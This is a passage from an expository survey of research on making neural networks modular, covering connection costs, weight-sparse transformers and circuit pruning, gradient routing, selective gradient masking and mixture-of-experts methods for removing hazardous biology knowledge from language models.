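The early evidence comes from simulated evolution, in which the best networks of each generation produce slightly altered copies. Kashtan and Alon (2005) repeatedly changed the goal as the networks evolved. In their main test problem, which Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) reused in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, a network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as objects. The goal might switch from detecting whether both sides contain an object to detecting whether either side does. Both goals need the same two detectors and differ only in how their outputs are combined.

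Evolution produced modular networks when the goal switched in this way. When the goal stayed fixed, it produced tangled networks that adapted more slowly to new goals. A network with two separate detectors adapts quickly because it only has to change its last step after a switch. But the effect is weak if the goal changes too slowly, and nobody knows how many natural environments change this way.

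Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and made connections costly instead. They selected networks for accuracy and, in about a quarter of cases, also for a low total cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. They then measured modularity by dividing each network into the groups that give the highest value of

*Q* = (share of connections inside groups) − (share expected by chance)

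For example, if there are two equal groups, chance would put half the connections inside them, so a network with 92 per cent inside has a *Q* of 0.42. Networks evolved with a connection cost reached that *Q* after 25,000 generations, compared with 0.18 for those without one. The networks with a cost were also more accurate. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", they typically adapted in 3 generations, while the others took 65. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also makes networks hierarchical, which further helps them adapt.

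Clune and colleagues found networks with perfect accuracy at many levels of modularity, so selecting for accuracy alone did not favor modular networks. Penalizing connections favored them because the accurate networks with the smallest penalty had few connections between groups of neurons.

However, the groups didn't always match the two halves of the problem. With a cost, the left and right pixels fell into different groups in 56 per cent of trials, and only 39 per cent of trials produced a pair of neurons that perfectly detected the left and right objects. The cost also raised *Q* on a task that needs all eight pixels together and has no natural halves. A high *Q* therefore doesn't show that each group has a job a person would recognise.

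### Weight-sparse transformers

Those networks were tiny, and evolution trained them rather than gradient descent. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a similar pressure to language models by limiting how many connections they could have. Their models resemble GPT-2 and learned from Python code. Each training step has two parts:

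1. Update all the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. In every weight matrix, keep a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

If only two of the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in a matrix can be nonzero, they become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept. The limit on nonzero weights starts loose and usually tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point.

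A concept spread over many neurons needs connections to all of them, which is wasteful when connections are scarce. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds that forcing weights to zero is a simple way to ensure a model has no interference weights, which are functionless connections between features.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. They searched for much smaller units than heads and MLP blocks. A node is a single neuron or a single channel, meaning one dimension that an attention head uses or that a component reads from or writes to in the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. Each node gets an adjustable number that decides whether it keeps working or stays fixed at its average activation. Gradient descent then adjusts these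 numbers to minimise

task loss + *k* × (number of nodes kept)

where *k* sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means that the right token typically gets a probability of about 86 per cent.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Ablating a circuit's few nodes in the full sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The main measure, however, was circuit size, not how many parts circuits shared. Smaller circuits leave less room for overlap, but they can still share parts.

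### How a sparse model closes a quotation

Python allows a string to start with a single or a double quotation mark, but it has to end with the same kind. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The opening mark writes to the residual stream. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that single and double marks use different channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
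3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string it attends back to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
4. The head copies the second neuron's signal from the opening mark to the current position. A positive signal makes a double mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

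The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Someone changing how the model closes strings would therefore have 32 other connections to check, which is feasible. The circuit isn't completely separate, though, and some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or two if the list is nested. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head makes the model write two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. As they predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use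 a similar method. This circuit is harder to isolate because its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A search that can switch off almost any part of a model may put together a circuit that the full model doesn't use. Jacob Drori tested this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication using models trained on simple stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, though less consistently on one of his three tasks.

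He then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when Rita ran", the right continuation was "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The normal task of choosing "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes. It is some reassurance that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but 30 is still very few for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

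Pruning could also pick the wrong method for a real task. Drori used sentences with a man's and a woman's name in which the right pronoun referred to the first person. A circuit could pass by checking the first name, or by checking the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The second method gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender. The full model was 81 per cent accurate on such sentences, so it can't have relied on that method, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on them.

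Drori stresses that these failures are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. He set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and he suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues' correct prediction about long lists is good evidence for the bracket circuit in particular, because it was about how the full model behaves on inputs that the search hadn't used. In the discussion of Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests testing circuits with random or adversarial combinations of ablations, as VPD does.

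### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the chip units built for multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues note that on Nvidia's H100 chip, those units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other units can do only about 60 trillion. They think better software could reduce the gap between sparse and dense models but not close it, so they don't expect models of this kind ever to match the most capable ones.

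Sparsity also limits what a model can learn. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But Gao and colleagues couldn't scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes this as a challenge.

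*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention in an already trained model sparse without worsening its predictions. This avoids training from scratch but leaves the MLP blocks dense. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 had interpretable neurons without any limit on connections, but such neurons can still belong to several circuits.

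### Bridges to a dense model

To work around the inefficiency of sparse models, Gao and colleagues train one as a readable stand-in for a dense model. Before every attention layer and MLP block, a two-part "bridge" converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training objective favors accurate conversion. It also favors hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, that make the same predictions as the dense model.

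A researcher can then find a node in the sparse model, change it and translate the change to the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with the channel that stores the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that started with a double mark and set the channel to its value for a single mark. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to end the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

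These preliminary results, from two tasks in a four-layer model, suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in ways the bridge can match. They don't show that the dense model processes it with a circuit like the sparse one's. The changes also affected activations rather than weights, so they left the dense model's circuits as entangled as before.

### Gradient routing

Someone who only wants to keep one skill separate doesn't have to make the whole model sparse. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let chosen training examples update only chosen parts of a network. In terms of the earlier example of two tasks that share a weight *w*, the update becomes

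Δ*w* = −*η* × [*m*ᴬ × *p* × (slope of A's loss) + *m*ᴮ × (1 − *p*) × (slope of B's loss)]

The masks *m*ᴬ and *m*ᴮ are usually 0 or 1. With *m*ᴬ = 1 and *m*ᴮ = 0, only A's examples can change *w*, so it settles at A's ideal value of 3 instead of the compromise of 2.8. Routing controls where the network stores what it learns from B, but the masks don't affect how the network computes its outputs. B's output can therefore still be *gw* + *v*, which depends on A's weight *w*.

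In a simple test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could rebuild those digits but produced nearly the same blur for every lower digit.

They also routed a language model's updates for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they hadn't routed the updates for those words. They call this absorption. Once one part of the network has a useful feature, the model uses it for related text too, which leaves less error for the other parts to correct.

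Absorption matters because developers can't label every example of an unwanted skill. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of those stories, routing the labelled ones to extra neurons and then deleting those neurons removed the ability better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. However, the model also got worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

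The damage was greater in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology texts (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with 32 steps of ordinary training and tested how easily it relearned the biology from two examples. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on the biology texts but only 0.03 higher on web text, so the routing had partly separated the two.

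*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduced this damage with a version called selective gradient masking. Examples of the unwanted subject update only a reserved set of neurons and attention heads. The method switches off these reserved parts on some of the other examples, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the model normally.

They tested how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved parts by teaching a 64-million-parameter model English and Spanish, then removing Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After the removal, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

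Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They then deleted these parts and trained the model on biology again to see how fast it recovered. It took 350 steps to match a model that had never had biology removed. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, took 50 steps. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6 per cent, a tiny penalty compared with that of sparse training. These models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text.

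### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models already divide their neurons into groups, but the groups don't necessarily match subjects, because the router learns whatever division reduces the loss. The evidence on what experts specialise in is mostly indirect. For instance, inneratom-ai's clustering test suggests that the experts' boundaries may not be special. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from the view that hazardous and general knowledge are mixed across a pretrained model's experts.

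The experts used most often for hazardous text tend to be general-purpose ones that are active on all text. Subtracting how often each expert is used for general text helps identify the more specialised ones. If one expert is used for 30 per cent of tokens in biology text and 28 per cent in general text, the difference is only 2 points. An expert with figures of 12 and 3 per cent has a difference of 9 points, so it is more specific to biology even though it is used less often in biology text than the first expert. Some experts are used more for one subject, but they also process other text, so a developer can't simply delete them.

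Nearly all the weights are nonzero even within one expert, so its circuits can be as entangled as those of an ordinary MLP block. Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights, since using only some of the weights on each token could reduce the pressure on circuits to share them.

Developers can also assign each expert a subject in advance. Cloud and colleagues tested this in the experiment with forest stories by training one expert on the labelled stories and another on everything else. It worked only when every forest story had a label. Otherwise, the general expert learned about forests from the unlabelled stories. Absorption could not prevent this because the two experts never worked on the same text.

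Jin and colleagues combine experts with gradient masking in a method called REX, which they applied to already trained models with up to 35 billion parameters. They copy the experts most specialised in the hazardous subject and weaken the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while the model processes general text without them. Extra loss terms train the router to send each kind of text to the right experts. They then delete the copies and use a light version of RMU to remove some of the remaining hazardous knowledge.

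In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. Further training on 250 million tokens raised the hazardous biology score from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. With the strongest rival method, the score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2.

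This is much better evidence on scale than the earlier experiments, but it doesn't show how well the removal would withstand a determined user who retrains the released model. In REX, developers put the copied experts back for this further training so that the copies can absorb new hazardous knowledge, then delete them again before release. Someone who downloads the released model wouldn't have those experts.

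### Separation and useful sharing

Separating two subjects can make a model worse at both if learning each helps with the other. When Shilov and colleagues left biology articles out of the Wikipedia training data, the model got worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though more computing time was available for them. Gradient masking harmed performance on these three subjects more than leaving out biology alone, but less than leaving out all four. A developer who wants to remove biology therefore has to decide how much knowledge of medicine they are willing to lose.

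Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that some losses of this kind may be unavoidable. General biology includes much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon, so removing all of that knowledge would also remove some general biology. They hope routing can at least make the trade-off less severe by isolating a narrower set of abilities than a data filter could.

Sparse training does not specify which mechanisms tasks should share. It may even encourage sharing, since a second copy of a mechanism would use up scarce connections. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. They suggest that wider models might separate these concepts, but also that a small amount of superposition may be the better solution. In that case, training would keep some circuits entangled however many neurons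 the model had.
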